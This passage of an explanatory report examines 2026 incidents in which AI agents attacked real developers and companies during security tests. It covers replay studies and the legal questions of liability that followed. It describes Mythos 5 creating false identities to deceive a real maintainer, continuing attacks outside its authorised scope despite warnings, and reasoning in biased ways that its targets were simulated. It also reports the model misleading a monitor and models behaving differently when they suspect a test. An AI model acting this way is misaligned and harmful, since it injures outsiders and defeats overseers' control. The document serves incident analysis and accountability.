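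AISI's study is Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues (2026), in *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour*. It relies on a feature of long runs. A model can hold only so much text at once, so from time to time it condenses its work into a summary and continues from that. The researchers took the summary from just before Mythos 5 submitted the malicious code and edited it in stages:

1. They replaced words such as "personas" that wrongly described real people as part of the exercise.
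2. They added up to 16 clarifications. One stated that the task had never named the maintainers, another that nothing inside the exercise used their software, and another that the attack would affect real people.
3. They let the model carry on for up to 50 turns, while another AI system with no internet access invented the outside world's responses.
4. Separately, they asked the model direct questions, such as whether the attack would harm a real person.

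They ran 25 replays at each of nine levels, from no clarifications to all 16, and repeated this for ten models.

With about four clarifications, Mythos 5 began to answer more often than not that the attack was harmful and out of scope, but it continued the attack in every replay, even with all 16 clarifications. It usually stopped only when the researchers added a section ordering it not to attack, and even then it continued in 3 of 25 replays.

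One of the 16 clarifications had already said that the maintainers were outside the authorised targets, so the order added little information and probably worked because it was an order. Opus 4.7 had shown a similar pattern in Anthropic's replays, where evidence that a company was real made little difference but a note forbidding access stopped it. An explicit prohibition is therefore an easy and useful precaution, although it reflects poorly on a model if it needs one before it will stop deceiving a stranger.

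One weakness of the experiment is that the edited summary still listed the attack among the next steps, so the model received both reasons to stop and a plan to continue. A person who took over such notes from a colleague might assume that somebody had already considered the objections. Järviniemi and colleagues also counted preparing an attack as continuing it, and they point out that operators normally set limits in the instructions rather than in a summary. But other models received the same notes, and one of them, Anthropic's newer Opus 5.5, never continued the attack.

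Anthropic's replays started from several points in the same run. Bot Mutiny gives these results for Mythos 5:

| Starting point | What Anthropic changed | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Before the attack | Nothing | It began the attack in 83 per cent of replays |
| Before the attack | Edited its earlier reasoning to note that real people might be harmed | It began the attack in 13 per cent |
| Middle or late in the attack | Nothing | It stopped of its own accord in 2 per cent |
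| Middle or late in the attack | Edited the record to show that it was dealing with real developers | It stopped in 5 per cent |

Timing explains much of the apparent disagreement between the two studies about whether it matters that the model knows its target is real. AISI's replays began after Mythos 5 had set up a false account and contacted the project, and Anthropic also found that almost nothing stopped the model at that stage. Anthropic suggests that this is the same "momentum" it had described in September. The most useful time for an operator to make a model stop and think is before its first action against anything outside the exercise.

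The studies also changed different things. AISI put facts into the model's notes, while Anthropic's most successful edit put a worry into the model's own reasoning. The fall from 83 to 13 per cent shows that Mythos 5 usually holds back once it has thought about harming real people, but not that better evidence would have prompted that thought.

### What the models said and what they did

Mythos 5 was one of several models whose actions did not match their answers. In the main comparison, all seven models consistently said, when asked, that the attack would harm a real person, but six often continued anyway. The size of the mismatch depends on the question. When the researchers asked only whether the maintainer was real, they found a clear mismatch in three models: Mythos 5, Opus 4.8 and Opus 5.

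Järviniemi and colleagues suggest that safety training may carry over better to direct questions than to long, difficult tasks. A simpler possibility is that a direct question makes the model consider harm it had not been thinking about. The models' reasoning gives this some support, because only 11 to 57 per cent of the replays that included an attack, depending on the model, contained any explicit thought about harm.

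Inattention can't be the whole explanation. In a larger set of simulated tests, the same researchers found that Mythos 5 mentioned real-world harm in 40 per cent of the runs in which it attacked, while GPT-6 Astra, OpenAI's newer model, did so in 99 per cent. Models sometimes attack after considering the harm, often on the grounds that the target is part of the task or that someone has given permission.

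Mythos 5's arguments for thinking the maintainer was fake were often poor. Järviniemi and colleagues asked it whether the maintainer was real and counted how often its answers used each of 15 kinds of argument that they considered clearly invalid. In 90 per cent of its answers, Mythos 5 cited a project file meant for an AI coding assistant, although many human programmers use such assistants. In 12 per cent it cited the date, 2026, as a sign of a simulation, although Anthropic had released the model in June of that year. In 17 per cent it argued that no proper exercise would authorise an attack on a stranger, so the stranger must belong to the exercise. It used this argument to justify carrying on, although the lack of authorisation was a good reason to stop.

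The researchers conclude that Mythos 5 was probably engaging in motivated reasoning, which is much the same as what Anthropic calls "biased reasoning". They argue that a lack of ability does not explain the errors, because less capable Claude models made fewer of them. They also note that every invalid argument pointed towards the maintainer being simulated. This is weaker evidence than it looks, because the maintainer was real and bad arguments were always more likely to support the false conclusion.

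A further experiment is more persuasive. In the 25 replays with all 16 clarifications, the researchers questioned Mythos 5 after every turn. As the attack went on, it said more and more often that the maintainer was simulated. They also asked Opus 5 to judge what the model had learned during each run. Opus 5 found that the new evidence counted against any link between the maintainer and the exercise in 18 of the 25 runs, and in favour of one in only one run. An honestly confused model should not make a claim more often as evidence against it accumulates. The judge was another Claude model, so this is not conclusive, but Anthropic found a similar pattern in its own incident with Mythos 5.

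The false identities can't help an investigator decide whether the agent knew it was doing wrong or thought it was in an exercise. An agent that knew it was doing wrong might hide its tracks, but one that thought it was in an exercise would also try to fool the simulated defenders. The deception still made the conduct more serious. Bot Mutiny reports that Anthropic called the false identities part of "a severe form of dishonesty" and said it had never seen a model manipulate real people in this way in an earlier incident or internal test.

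### Why did newer models attack less?

Replays of one incident can't show whether Mythos 5 is unusual, so Järviniemi and colleagues built 100 simulated security exercises, each with a stated target. Each model began with a summary of failed attempts to solve the exercise. They recorded how often each model tried to deliver malicious code to an outsider, and the main reason it gave when it did not try.

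| Model | Tried to deliver malicious code | Main reason for holding back |
|---|---|---|
| Mythos 5 | 60% | Practical obstacles |
| GPT-6 Astra | 32% | Out of scope or harmful |
| Opus 4.8 | 8% | Practical obstacles |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 7% | Out of scope or harmful |
| Opus 5 | 1% | Out of scope or harmful |
| Mythos 5.1 | 0.3% | Out of scope or harmful |
| Opus 5.5 | 0% | Out of scope or harmful |
| GPT-5.5 | 0% | Practical obstacles |

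The last two models have the same score, but the grounds for confidence in them differ. Opus 5.5 mostly held back because it judged an attack wrong or outside its task, while GPT-5.5 mostly did not see how to carry one out. A more capable model with GPT-5.5's outlook might well attack. OpenAI's models did attack more often with each release, a trend AISI had already reported in *GPT-6 Astra performs unsanctioned supply-chain attacks in simulations* (2026). The figure for Opus 4.8 is probably too low, because the model ran out of room for text in 153 of its 200 runs.

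Anthropic's newer models attacked far less often than Mythos 5. The same was true in Anthropic's replays, where newer models began the attack in 0 to 13 per cent of cases. Anthropic suggests that better alignment training may have contributed to the drop, according to XenoSpectrum. AISI cannot rule out that the newer models behaved well because they recognised a test. Mythos 5 raised the possibility that someone was testing its alignment in only 2 per cent of the simulated runs, while the newer Claude models did so much more often.

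Such tests can overstate the danger when a model thinks the outside world is fake, because it may do things it would not do to real people. They can also understate the danger, because a model that thinks somebody is checking its conduct may behave unusually well. In 89 per cent of its runs, GPT-6 Astra stated that the results it was receiving were fabricated, which makes its 32 per cent rate hard to interpret. The very low rates for the newer Claude models may instead be too low, if those models thought they were being checked.

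Both explanations could be true, since training might make a model more careful and also better at spotting tests. To separate them, someone would have to run the same scenario with and without the clues that reveal it is a test. The LessWrong contributor cheema (2026) argues in *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness* that Anthropic reports too little of this evidence. Anthropic found signs that awareness of a test had shaped a choice in 43 per cent of its audits of Mythos 5.2, up from 35 per cent for Mythos 5.1, but said little about how the behaviour changed.

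AISI's replays are another reason for caution. Opus 5 and Mythos 5.1 almost never attacked in the 100 simulated exercises, but they often continued Mythos 5's attack when researchers placed them in the middle of it. A newer model may be much less likely to start such an attack and still be poor at abandoning one that another agent started.

### Who acted, and why

An investigator should grade the evidence about who acted separately from the evidence about why, as Lemieux and Abouzeid did in *Deviant Machines*. Activity logs can show that an agent created an account and submitted code, regardless of the reasons it gave. A single grade covering both would make the suspected motive seem as certain as the logged actions.

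To explain the act, the investigator needs a list of possible causes. *Incident Analysis for AI Agents* (Ezell, Roberts-Gaal and Chan, 2025) offers one way to build it, dividing causes into system factors, such as training data; contextual factors, such as hostile instructions planted where an agent will read them; and cognitive factors, such as misunderstanding a request. For AISI's incident, the system factors would include Mythos 5's training and the missing filters. The open internet, the faulty instructions and the accounts left by other agents are contextual factors, and the model's claim that the maintainer was simulated is a cognitive factor.

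These categories do not separate human failures from model failures, since people choose the training and most of the context. The framework is therefore useful at the start of an investigation for identifying conditions to test, before anyone has decided whom to blame.

The next step is to vary those conditions one at a time. A replay that starts in the middle of an attack measures whether a model will stop, but it may reveal little about whether the model would have started. Comparisons between models are also less fair when all of them continue from a record that one of them wrote. Starting each model from the same neutral point, as AISI did in its 100 exercises, avoids that problem but loses some of the detail of the real event.

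Investigators also need to know how often the behaviour has occurred unnoticed. Without searching past records, they can mistake a pattern that lasted months for an isolated event. By the time of its August disclosure, AISI had searched around 40,000 of its past transcripts for similar conduct, according to iTnews' *Anthropic's Mythos 5 targeted real developers in UK cyber test*.

A model's stated reasoning may be self-serving, so it deserves more weight when it counts against the model's later actions than when it excuses them. For example, Opus 4.7's reasoning identified its target as a real company. Järviniemi and colleagues acknowledge that they relied heavily on the models' reasoning and answers and had no clear way to verify either, but they add that they could not have understood the incident at all without the reasoning.

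Access to records limits what each investigator can establish. AISI had the full transcripts but no detailed information about Mythos 5's training, so it could show that the model's reasoning was biased but could only hypothesise that training had favoured convenient conclusions. Anthropic could examine the training. It also admitted that before release it had never tried an exercise that had no permitted solution and mixed signs of simulation and reality. Replaying the model would not have revealed this human failure.

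To assess human decisions, the investigator has to reconstruct what people knew at the time, what others in their position normally did and how burdensome a precaution would have been. Messages, risk assessments and interviews matter more here than experiments. The investigator also has to guard against hindsight throughout, because leaving a connection open looks much more reckless after an agent has misused it.

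The October studies leave the human failures largely unexamined. AISI stated that its report covered only the part played by alignment, and Anthropic was assessing its own model. The public account of AISI's mistakes therefore comes mainly from AISI, which has been frank about them but was still judging itself. AISI is sharing the transcripts with METR for an independent review, which could correct this imbalance if METR also examines how AISI made its decisions.

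### Why the causes do not add up to 100 per cent

Even a perfect investigation could not divide an incident into, say, 60 per cent human failure and 40 per cent model failure. An example with invented numbers shows why.

Suppose a test run harms an outsider only if three things happen: someone has left an internet connection open (5 per cent of runs), the model attacks an outsider (80 per cent of runs with a connection), and the monitor misses the attack (90 per cent of attacks). The risk of harm in any one run is then 5% × 80% × 90%, or 3.6 per cent.

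| Improvement | Calculation | Risk | Reduction |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 5% × 80% × 90% | 3.6% | |
| A model that attacks 30% of the time | 5% × 30% × 90% | 1.35% | 62.5% |
| Isolation that fails in 0.5% of runs | 0.5% × 80% × 90% | 0.36% | 90% |
| A monitor that misses 10% of attacks | 5% × 80% × 10% | 0.4% | About 89% |

The three reductions add up to about 241 per cent because each improvement would prevent many of the same harmful runs. Better sandbox isolation would have removed 90 per cent of the risk, but that does not make the model responsible for only the remaining 10, since a better model would have removed 62.5 per cent.

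The order of the repairs also changes how important each one seems. Switching to the better model lowers the risk by 2.25 percentage points if it is done first, but by only 0.225 points if it is done after the isolation is improved, because little risk remains by then. A company that repairs its sandbox first can therefore make the model's disposition to attack look trivial, even though that disposition hasn't changed.

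The percentages also do not rank the causes. Isolation reduces the risk most in the table because the example assumes a tenfold improvement in isolation and a much smaller one in the model. If training could bring the rate of attack down to 3 per cent, the better model would cut the risk by about 96 per cent, more than the better isolation would. The figures show how much each available repair would reduce the risk, which an engineer needs to know, but they do not measure fault, which also depends on what each party knew and had a duty to do.

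AISI's incident matches a version of the example in which the connection is open in every run. The risk then rises to 72 per cent, because only the model and the monitor are left to prevent harm. The better model would cut the risk to 27 per cent, and the better monitor would cut it to 8 per cent. Restoring the isolation would cut it to 0.36 per cent, and nobody would need to understand why the model attacks. AISI (2026) took the same view in its October post on the investigation, writing that test environments must prevent harm "regardless of whether they behave as expected".

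The arithmetic also assumes that improving one safeguard leaves the others unchanged, which is often false. A persistent model may search for a way onto the internet, so its disposition affects how often isolation fails. Mythos 5's reasoning misled one of Anthropic's monitors, so its disposition also affected how often monitoring failed. Suppose the better model in the example also reasons more honestly, so the monitor misses 60 per cent of its attacks instead of 90. The risk falls to 0.9 per cent, and the same change in training removes 75 per cent of the original risk rather than the 62.5 per cent in the table.

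## Does it matter in law that the AI acted on its own?

Whether the AI acted on its own usually matters little in civil law but a great deal in criminal law. A civil court asks whether a company took reasonable care, sold a safe product or told the truth, and a company can fail at any of these without wanting its AI to attack anyone. Most hacking offences require a person who meant to break in. The incidents of 2026 have led to at least two lawsuits and a federal inquiry in the United States, but apparently no judgment or public settlement by early December.

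### Negligence and the price of a precaution

To win a negligence claim in the United States or England, a claimant must show that the defendant owed them a duty of care and breached it, and that the breach caused foreseeable damage.

The duty of care is fairly clear if an agent injures a person or damages property. California's Civil Code makes everyone responsible for injuries caused by their "want of ordinary care", and the California Legislature started from that rule when it analysed a bill on AI. But the state's Supreme Court treated purely financial loss differently in *Southern California Gas Leak Cases* (2019), where it refused to let local businesses recover the income they lost when a gas leak drove thousands of residents away. On that reasoning, the car-rental firms that lost their bookings in the PocketOS deletion would struggle to sue anyone for negligence in California, however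 careless the companies involved had been.

American lawyers often explain breach with a formula from *United States v. Carroll Towing* (1947). A barge had broken loose and sunk in New York Harbor while nobody was aboard to look after it. Judge Learned Hand reasoned that an owner should take a precaution if its burden (B) is smaller than the probability of the harm (P) multiplied by the size of the loss (L):

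B < P × L

Suppose an evaluator can pay $50,000 to check that a test network is isolated before running a dangerous model on it. Without the check, there is a 1 per cent chance of a $20 million loss. The expected loss is 0.01 × $20 million, or $200,000. That is four times the cost of the check, so an evaluator that skips it is negligent by Hand's test.

This assumes that the check would catch every fault. If it caught 80 per cent of them, it would still be worth buying, because it would remove $160,000 of expected loss. It would cost more than it saved only if it caught fewer than 25 per cent.

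The $20 million also includes other people's losses. If strangers would bear $18 million of that, the evaluator's own expected loss is only 0.01 × $2 million, or $20,000. An evaluator that considered only its own losses would then save money by skipping the check, but liability gives it a reason to count the strangers' losses too.

A model that is more likely to attack outsiders raises P, which makes the same check more valuable. An operator that blames an unusually reckless model may therefore be describing a reason it should have been more careful, provided it knew, or should have known, what the model was like. Real cases rarely provide such precise figures, and English courts weigh the same considerations without the formula.

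The claimant must then prove causation, normally by showing that the harm would not have happened but for the breach. Replay experiments are unusually good evidence of this. When Anthropic added a note from the operator forbidding access, Opus 4.7 left the real company alone in every replay. A claimant could argue from this that leaving out the instruction caused the intrusion. The defendant could answer that another AI model had generated part of the environment used in the replays. A court would probably want an independent expert to repeat the experiments.

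A defendant may also argue that the model's attack was a new cause that broke the link between the defendant's carelessness and the harm. American courts sometimes accept this argument when a third person deliberately commits a crime. They are much less likely to accept it when the defendant was careless because it failed to guard against the risk of that act. The reason to isolate a hacking test is that the agent might attack something outside it, so the argument is weak for a defendant that failed to isolate its test.

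### How each incident makes the next one foreseeable

Hand's formula also shows why "nobody expected this" gets weaker with each disclosure. The probabilities here are invented, and the potential loss and the cost of the check are the same as before:

| What a careful operator would know | Estimated chance of the loss | Expected loss | Skipping the $50,000 check |
|---|---|---|---|
| No agent has attacked an outsider during a test | 0.1% | $20,000 | Reasonable |
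| One developer has reported such an attack | 0.5% | $100,000 | Negligent |
| Several developers have reported them | 1% | $200,000 | Negligent |

The true risk may be the same in all three rows. What changes is the estimate a careful operator would make.

There were some warnings before the summer. The commentary *Did OpenAI hack Hugging Face or didn't they?* pointed out that a paper of 11 May about the ExploitGym test, with co-authors from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, had already recorded agents straying from their assigned targets. OpenAI's GPT-5.5 captured 210 of the hidden pieces of data, but only 120 counted because it reached the other 90 through a flaw other than the one specified.

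Those agents had still attacked only practice systems, which is very different from breaking into a company. But the law usually requires only that a defendant could have foreseen the general kind of harm, not the details. In *Hughes v Lord Advocate* (1963), a Scottish case, workers had left a manhole open with paraffin lamps around it. A boy knocked a lamp in, and an unexpected explosion burned him. The House of Lords held the workers' employer liable because burns from a lamp were foreseeable, even though the explosion was not. Similarly, OpenAI did not need to foresee an unknown flaw in a package store if it could foresee that its agents would look for a way out.

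Courts judge foreseeability by what the defendant could have known when it acted. Anthropic found its incidents by searching old runs, so it can claim surprise more credibly than AISI, whose agents began targeting outsiders four days after OpenAI's announcement. A company's private knowledge also counts, and OpenAI had weeks of its own warnings. By the autumn, any operator would have struggled to call such an attack unforeseeable. The Independent Tribune's *When AI goes rogue* argued that the more often agents break into systems, the easier it becomes to argue in negligence claims that the next breach was foreseeable.

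A developer that studies its model's dangerous tendencies and publishes the results therefore gives future claimants evidence against itself and against every operator that read the results and carried on as before.

### "The AI did it" as a defence

The best-known attempt at this defence failed in *Moffatt v. Air Canada* (2024). Jake Moffatt had asked the airline's chatbot about bereavement fares after his grandmother died. The chatbot told him he could book at the normal price and claim the discount within 90 days. Air Canada refused to pay because its policy did not allow claims after travel.

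Air Canada argued before British Columbia's Civil Resolution Tribunal that it was not liable for what its chatbot had told Jake Moffatt, a customer. The tribunal took this as a suggestion that the chatbot was "a separate legal entity that is responsible for its own actions" and called it a remarkable submission. It held the airline liable for negligent misrepresentation because the chatbot was part of Air Canada's website and the airline had not taken reasonable care to make it accurate. Moffatt received C$812.02, including interest and fees.

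The decision is a useful example but a weak precedent, because it came from a small-claims tribunal and does not bind other courts. It also concerned a company's statements to its own customer, so it does not settle what an operator owes to a stranger whom its agent attacks.

California has gone further with a statute, AB 316, which added section 1714.46 to its Civil Code and has been in force since 1 January 2026. It bars civil defendants who "developed, modified, or used" an AI that allegedly harmed the claimant from pleading that the AI "autonomously caused the harm". This can cover a developer, an outside evaluator and a customer.

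The law leaves other defences open. A defendant may still:

- dispute that the AI caused the harm at all;
- argue that the harm was not foreseeable;
- present evidence that another person or entity was partly at fault;
- raise any other affirmative defence, such as that the claimant waited too long to sue.

The Legislature amended AB 316 in September 2025 to clarify these exceptions. The law firm Baker Botts calls the prohibition "narrow but targeted". AB 316 creates no new liability, and a claimant still has to prove every part of the case. A defendant also presumably can't assign part of the fault to the model, because a model is not a person or legal entity.

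It will be difficult to separate the barred defence from the permitted one about foreseeability. A company cannot argue that the agent decided by itself to delete the records, but it can argue that no careful company would have expected the agent to do so. The two arguments rely on many of the same facts, but only the second requires the company to discuss its own conduct: what it knew, how it tested the agent and what it let the agent access.

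Andrew Ferguson, who chairs the US Federal Trade Commission (FTC), the consumer-protection agency, has also rejected the idea that an AI agent can take the blame. At a Reuters event on 25 September 2026, he said that when a person tells a tool to do something and it does it, nobody asks "what do we do about the tool?" *A view from DC* (Zweifel-Keegan) reports that Ferguson also criticised describing agents as if they were people, which he sees as an attempt to shield companies from liability. *Rogue AI Is Becoming a Corporate Alibi* (Brinsa, 2026) welcomed the remarks on similar grounds.

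Ferguson's comparison fits an agent that follows instructions. It fits the Hugging Face intrusion less well, because nobody at OpenAI told the agents to attack Hugging Face. His conclusion can still hold, since an owner who leaves a dangerous machine running unattended is also responsible for what it does. But that argument depends on whether the owner took enough care, which requires evidence about what the owner knew.

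The remarks surprised some observers because Ferguson had opposed an earlier FTC action against Rytr, a company whose AI writing tool could produce fake reviews. He argued in 2024 that the agency should not punish a developer because others might misuse its product, and under his leadership the FTC later cancelled the order against Rytr. The two positions conflict less than they seem to, because Rytr's customers would have written the fake reviews, whereas OpenAI was running its own agents.

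### When the model is a defective product

A company that successfully blames its model in a negligence case may weaken its defense in a product liability case. Product liability makes a manufacturer pay for harm that a defective product causes, often without proof that the manufacturer was careless. A company that says its model tends to attack strangers comes close to admitting that the model is defective.

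In the United States, state law governs these claims, and courts still disagree about whether software is a product. In *Garcia v. Character Technologies* (2025), which followed the death of a 14-year-old chatbot user, a federal judge in Florida let product liability claims against the app's maker proceed insofar as they concerned the app's design. The parties later settled, so the case produced no final ruling on liability.

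Many states require a claimant who alleges a faulty design to show that a reasonable alternative existed. For most products, this requires an engineer's opinion, which is partly guesswork. For Mythos 5, a claimant could point to the version that Anthropic trained to accept failure but did not choose. The claimant would still have to show that this version would probably have stopped, which would be difficult because the two versions scored similarly on alignment tests.

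The test incidents also fit product liability poorly. OpenAI's research prototype was not for sale, and the damage was mostly to companies' data and systems. American courts generally limit a business that has lost only money, or only the use of the product itself, to claims under its contract with the seller. A person physically injured by a released agent would have the strongest product liability claim.

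The European Union has settled part of this argument with its revised Product Liability Directive (EU) 2024/2853, which expressly treats software, including AI systems, as a product and its developer as a manufacturer. Member states have until 9 December 2026 to put it into national law, and it covers products that reach the market or enter service after that date. The 1985 directive still governs earlier products. A claimant in a country that misses the deadline may have to wait to rely on the new rules, because a directive does not by itself create obligations between private parties.

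Several of the new rules make a model explanation more dangerous for developers:

- A product is defective if it lacks the safety that people are entitled to expect. Courts must consider how it may behave after learning or acquiring new features.
- A court can order a manufacturer to disclose relevant evidence once the claimant has shown a plausible case. If the manufacturer refuses, the court presumes that the product was defective.
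- A court can also presume a defect, or that the defect caused the harm, if technical complexity makes proof excessively difficult and the claimant shows that it is likely.
- A third party's contribution to the harm does not reduce what the manufacturer owes the injured person.

The last rule limits how much a developer gains by blaming the operator. If a defective agent injures a bystander, the developer can't reduce the bystander's claim by showing that a customer gave the agent too much access, though it can seek a contribution from the customer afterwards. If the careless customer is the injured person, however, a court may reduce or refuse compensation.

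A manufacturer can still escape liability by proving that scientific and technical knowledge at the time could not have revealed the defect, although some countries may restrict this defence. The defence would be hard to use if the model's developer had reported milder versions of the same behaviour before release.

The directive compensates only natural persons, for death, injury (including medically recognised psychological harm), damage to property, and the loss of data not used professionally. PocketOS and Hugging Face could not claim under it, and a professor who lost lecture notes probably could not either. A person whose agent deleted 700 gigabytes of family photographs might have a claim, at least for the cost of restoring them.

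In 2022 the European Commission proposed a companion law, the AI Liability Directive, to help people suing over an operator's or developer's fault. It would have let courts presume in some cases that a breach of duty had caused the AI's harmful output. In February 2025 the Commission announced that it would withdraw the proposal because it saw no prospect of agreement. The EU has eased the burden of proof for claims about defective AI products but has left most claims about careless operators to national law. An injured European may therefore find it easier to sue the developer over the model than the operator over the set-up, even if the set-up contributed more to the harm.

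### Can there be a hacking offence without a hacker?

The main US federal hacking law, the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act (CFAA), punishes people who intentionally access a computer without authorisation. Under Justice Department policy, prosecutors must also be ready to prove that the defendant knew the facts that made the access unauthorised (Johnson, 2026, *The legal questions raised by agentic AI hacks*).

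The responsibility gap is widest in criminal law, where an undirected intrusion may leave no one guilty. OpenAI's agents wrote that Hugging Face was out of bounds, but a model can't be a defendant. OpenAI's employees can be, but nothing published so far suggests that any of them knew agents were inside Hugging Face during the attack. On that evidence, no person both committed the act and had a guilty mind. Leonard Bailey, a former head of the Justice Department's cybersecurity unit, told Johnson that he "would not be looking at a CFAA charge" under the present statute.

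The law professor Paul Ohm illustrated for senators how odd this result is. He said that if they replaced "AI agent" with "OpenAI employee" in the reports on the incident, the text would read like an indictment with a confession attached. The substitution shows how serious the conduct was, but it does not solve the legal problem, because it supplies the human intent that is missing.

Elimu Kajunju, a lawyer who advises on AI governance, argued to Johnson that only the first company could say it did not know its agents might do this, and that a later intrusion would be at least "knowing". That is a good argument for recklessness, but it is weaker under the CFAA, because knowing that an agent may someday attack somebody is different from intending to enter a particular computer. The statute mentions recklessness only in relation to damage that results from intentional access.

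American courts also treat deliberate ignorance as knowledge. A manager who believed that agents were probably attacking outsiders, and switched off the monitor to avoid finding out, could not argue in defence that they never saw the alert. OpenAI's missed warnings look more like disorganisation. On 27 June, its staff knew that agents had entered parts of OpenAI's own network where they did not belong, but this is not the same as knowing that the agents were in another company's network.

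Another reply is to look for fault in the company as a whole. US law holds a corporation responsible for crimes that its employees commit within their jobs and at least partly for its benefit. In *United States v. Bank of New England* (1987), a federal appeals court also allowed a jury to treat the combined knowledge of different employees as the bank's. A prosecutor could try to combine the knowledge of the OpenAI team that saw the message board in May with that of the responders in June, but even this would not obviously amount to an intention to enter Hugging Face.

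Australia's federal Criminal Code is broader and allows a court to find a company at fault because its corporate culture encouraged or tolerated an offence. This could matter to OpenAI, whose agents took data from Australian government websites. Prosecutors would still have to attribute the access to the company, and the rule was written for human staff rather than AI agents.

Britain has the same problem, because the Computer Misuse Act 1990 requires a person to know that the access is unauthorised. The London law firm Mishcon de Reya sees a possible gap and asks whether negligently or recklessly releasing a system that can cause real cyber harm should be an offence. An offence based on recklessness would fit the facts better than applying laws written for deliberate intruders to people who lost control of a test. Legislators would have to draft it carefully, since safety evaluators run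 dangerous models on purpose and the public benefits from what they learn.

The gap affects victims too. Soon after OpenAI's disclosure, the law firm Alston & Bird (2026) noted that the CFAA allows some civil claims as well as prosecutions. A civil claimant must still prove a violation of the statute, however, and the *Independent Tribune* reported that, in several law firms' view, no court had yet decided how to find intent when an AI program rather than a human causes an intrusion.

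The closest litigation concerns an agent that was doing what its users had asked. In March 2026, as Wu describes, a federal court stopped Perplexity, an AI company, from using its browser agent to shop on Amazon for customers. An appeals court ruled in August that Amazon was unlikely to succeed on a claim in this area of law. The dispute was about whose permission the agent needed. The Hugging Face intrusion differs because the agent obviously lacked permission, but no person meant to enter.

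### The cases against OpenAI

In the first lawsuit, filed in San Francisco on 29 September, the non-profit Legal Advocates for Safe Science and Technology (LASST) is trying to get around that problem by suing OpenAI under California law. Bot Mutiny's *Nonprofit Sues OpenAI Over Agents' Hugging Face Breach* (2026) reports that LASST relies on the state's computer-crime statute, which covers anyone who knowingly and without permission accesses a computer "or cause[s] to be accessed". Those last words could cover a company that did not itself enter the system. LASST cites AB 316 to stop OpenAI from arguing that the agents acted alone.

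AB 316 can remove the excuse that the AI acted on its own, but the computer-crime statute still requires knowledge. This is probably why the suit alleges, as Law360's *OpenAI Knew AI Was Rogue Before Hugging Face, Suit Says* highlights, that OpenAI already knew its agents were running out of control. Another problem for LASST is that the agents attacked Hugging Face, while the statute gives a civil claim to the owner or lessee of an affected computer and AB 316 refers to harm "to the plaintiff".

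According to Liu (2026), in *Senate Hearing Weighs Threats From Unrestrained AI Agents After OpenAI Hack*, LASST is seeking a court order forbidding OpenAI and its agents to enter other people's systems without permission, but is not seeking damages. OpenAI accepts that the breach was serious but calls the suit "completely without merit".

California's own case is a greater threat. Attorney General Rob Bonta sued OpenAI on 16 November for breaking the state's Unfair Competition Law and for creating a public nuisance, which is an unreasonable interference with a right that the public shares. The *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief* dismisses talk of "rogue" AI as science fiction and calls the attack "entirely foreseeable". It gives a pure operator explanation, alleging that OpenAI used a flawed environment, without proper oversight, to test models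 it knew were dangerous.

The state does not have to show that anyone at OpenAI wanted to hack Hugging Face. It alleges in the unfair-competition claim that OpenAI misled the public by promising secure sandboxes and constant monitoring. A company can break such a promise through carelessness, and the model's motives are almost irrelevant to whether the promise was true. Knowledge of the danger is likely to matter for the nuisance claim. In *People v. ConAgra* (2017), a California appeals court held paint companies liable for promoting lead paint for use inside homes when they knew it was hazardous. Bonta's lawyers therefore stress that OpenAI had warned about AI-powered cyberattacks for nearly a decade.

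They also use the model's record as evidence against its operator. OpenAI told the state that it had lost control of its agents more than 80 times during testing. *California sues OpenAI over the Hugging Face attack by its AI agents* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that earlier episodes involved the RubyGems software repository and the Wikimedia Foundation, and that some agents reached employee records containing names, birth dates and addresses. Each example supports explaining the incident by the model's behaviour, but also makes it harder for OpenAI to say that it was surprised.

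California wants an injunction, the surrender of improper gains, an order to end the nuisance, and penalties of $2,500 per violation. If each of 80 incidents counted once, the penalties would total only $200,000. They could be far higher, because California courts have sometimes counted each misleading communication as a separate violation. The injunction may matter more to OpenAI than the money, since it could let a judge set conditions on future tests.

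OpenAI answered that it was working on "misaligned model activity" and that the suit targets a problem faced by "every major AI lab", according to The Straits Times' *California sues OpenAI over Hugging Face hack* (2026). The second point may be a fair complaint about being singled out, but it is a risky defence, because a careful laboratory should expect a problem that every major laboratory faces. Common practice is only some evidence of reasonable care. Learned Hand made this point in *The T.J. Hooper* (1932), in which two tugs lost their barges in a storm after setting out without working radios. Few tug companies supplied radios, but the court held the tugs' owner liable because a whole industry can be too slow to adopt a sensible precaution.

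The FTC is also investigating, a spokesperson confirmed, according to the Associated Press' *FTC is Investigating OpenAI and Anthropic Over Possible risks to Consumers* (2026). Zweifel-Keegan reports that the inquiry also covers METR, the evaluator examining Anthropic's incidents, and concerns safety controls on agents, the handling of consumer data and agents that left their sandboxes. The Milwaukee Sun's *FTC probes AI labs over potential risks to consumers* adds that the agency plans to seek testimony from executives. The FTC can act against unfair or deceptive practices without proving intent, but a claim of unfairness requires substantial injury that consumers could not reasonably avoid. That may be hard to show when most of the known victims are organisations.

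Some senators want a simpler rule. Josh Hawley, who chaired the September hearing, summarised his view as "if you break it, you pay for it", and Roll Call's *Senators debate liability for ‘rogue’ AI agents* (2026) reported that he was preparing a bill to make technology companies liable for attacks by their agents. Ohm suggested strict liability, meaning liability without proof of fault, for agents that cause death, physical injury or damage to critical infrastructure. Such a rule would spare victims most of the argument over whether the model or the set-up was to blame and leave the companies to settle it among themselves.

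### How contracts move the loss

Contracts usually settle that second argument. A software supplier typically disclaims most promises about how its product will behave and caps its liability, often at the fees the customer paid over the previous year. Suppose a customer pays $10,000 a year for an agent that destroys records worth $400,000. Under such a cap, the customer recovers at most $10,000, even if everyone agrees the model was at fault.

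Developers and evaluators can also agree to cover each other's losses, in what lawyers call an indemnity. Suppose an agent breaks into a stranger's system during a test and the stranger wins $2 million from the developer. The evaluator has agreed to cover up to $1.5 million of losses from "failure to isolate the test network". If that failure caused the loss, the evaluator owes $1.5 million and the developer pays the remaining $500,000. If the model's behaviour caused it, the developer pays all $2 million. If both did, as in most of the incidents of 2026, the outcome depends on whether the clause requires the failure to be the only cause, the main cause or just one cause.

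A company's public explanation of an incident can therefore cost it money. In a dispute over a clause like this, Irregular's statement that one incident revealed nothing notable about the models would help the developer, and Anthropic's admission of two alignment issues would help the evaluator. But both companies may care more about their reputations than about a claim against a business partner.

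A contract binds only the parties to it. Hugging Face had not agreed to cap what OpenAI might owe it for an intrusion, and an indemnity between two companies does not stop a victim from suing either of them. An indemnity is also worth no more than the assets and insurance of the company that gave it, which matters when a small testing firm indemnifies a very large developer. California law does not let a company contract out of responsibility for its own fraud or wilful injury, and the new EU directive does not let a manufacturer limit its liability to an injured person by contract.

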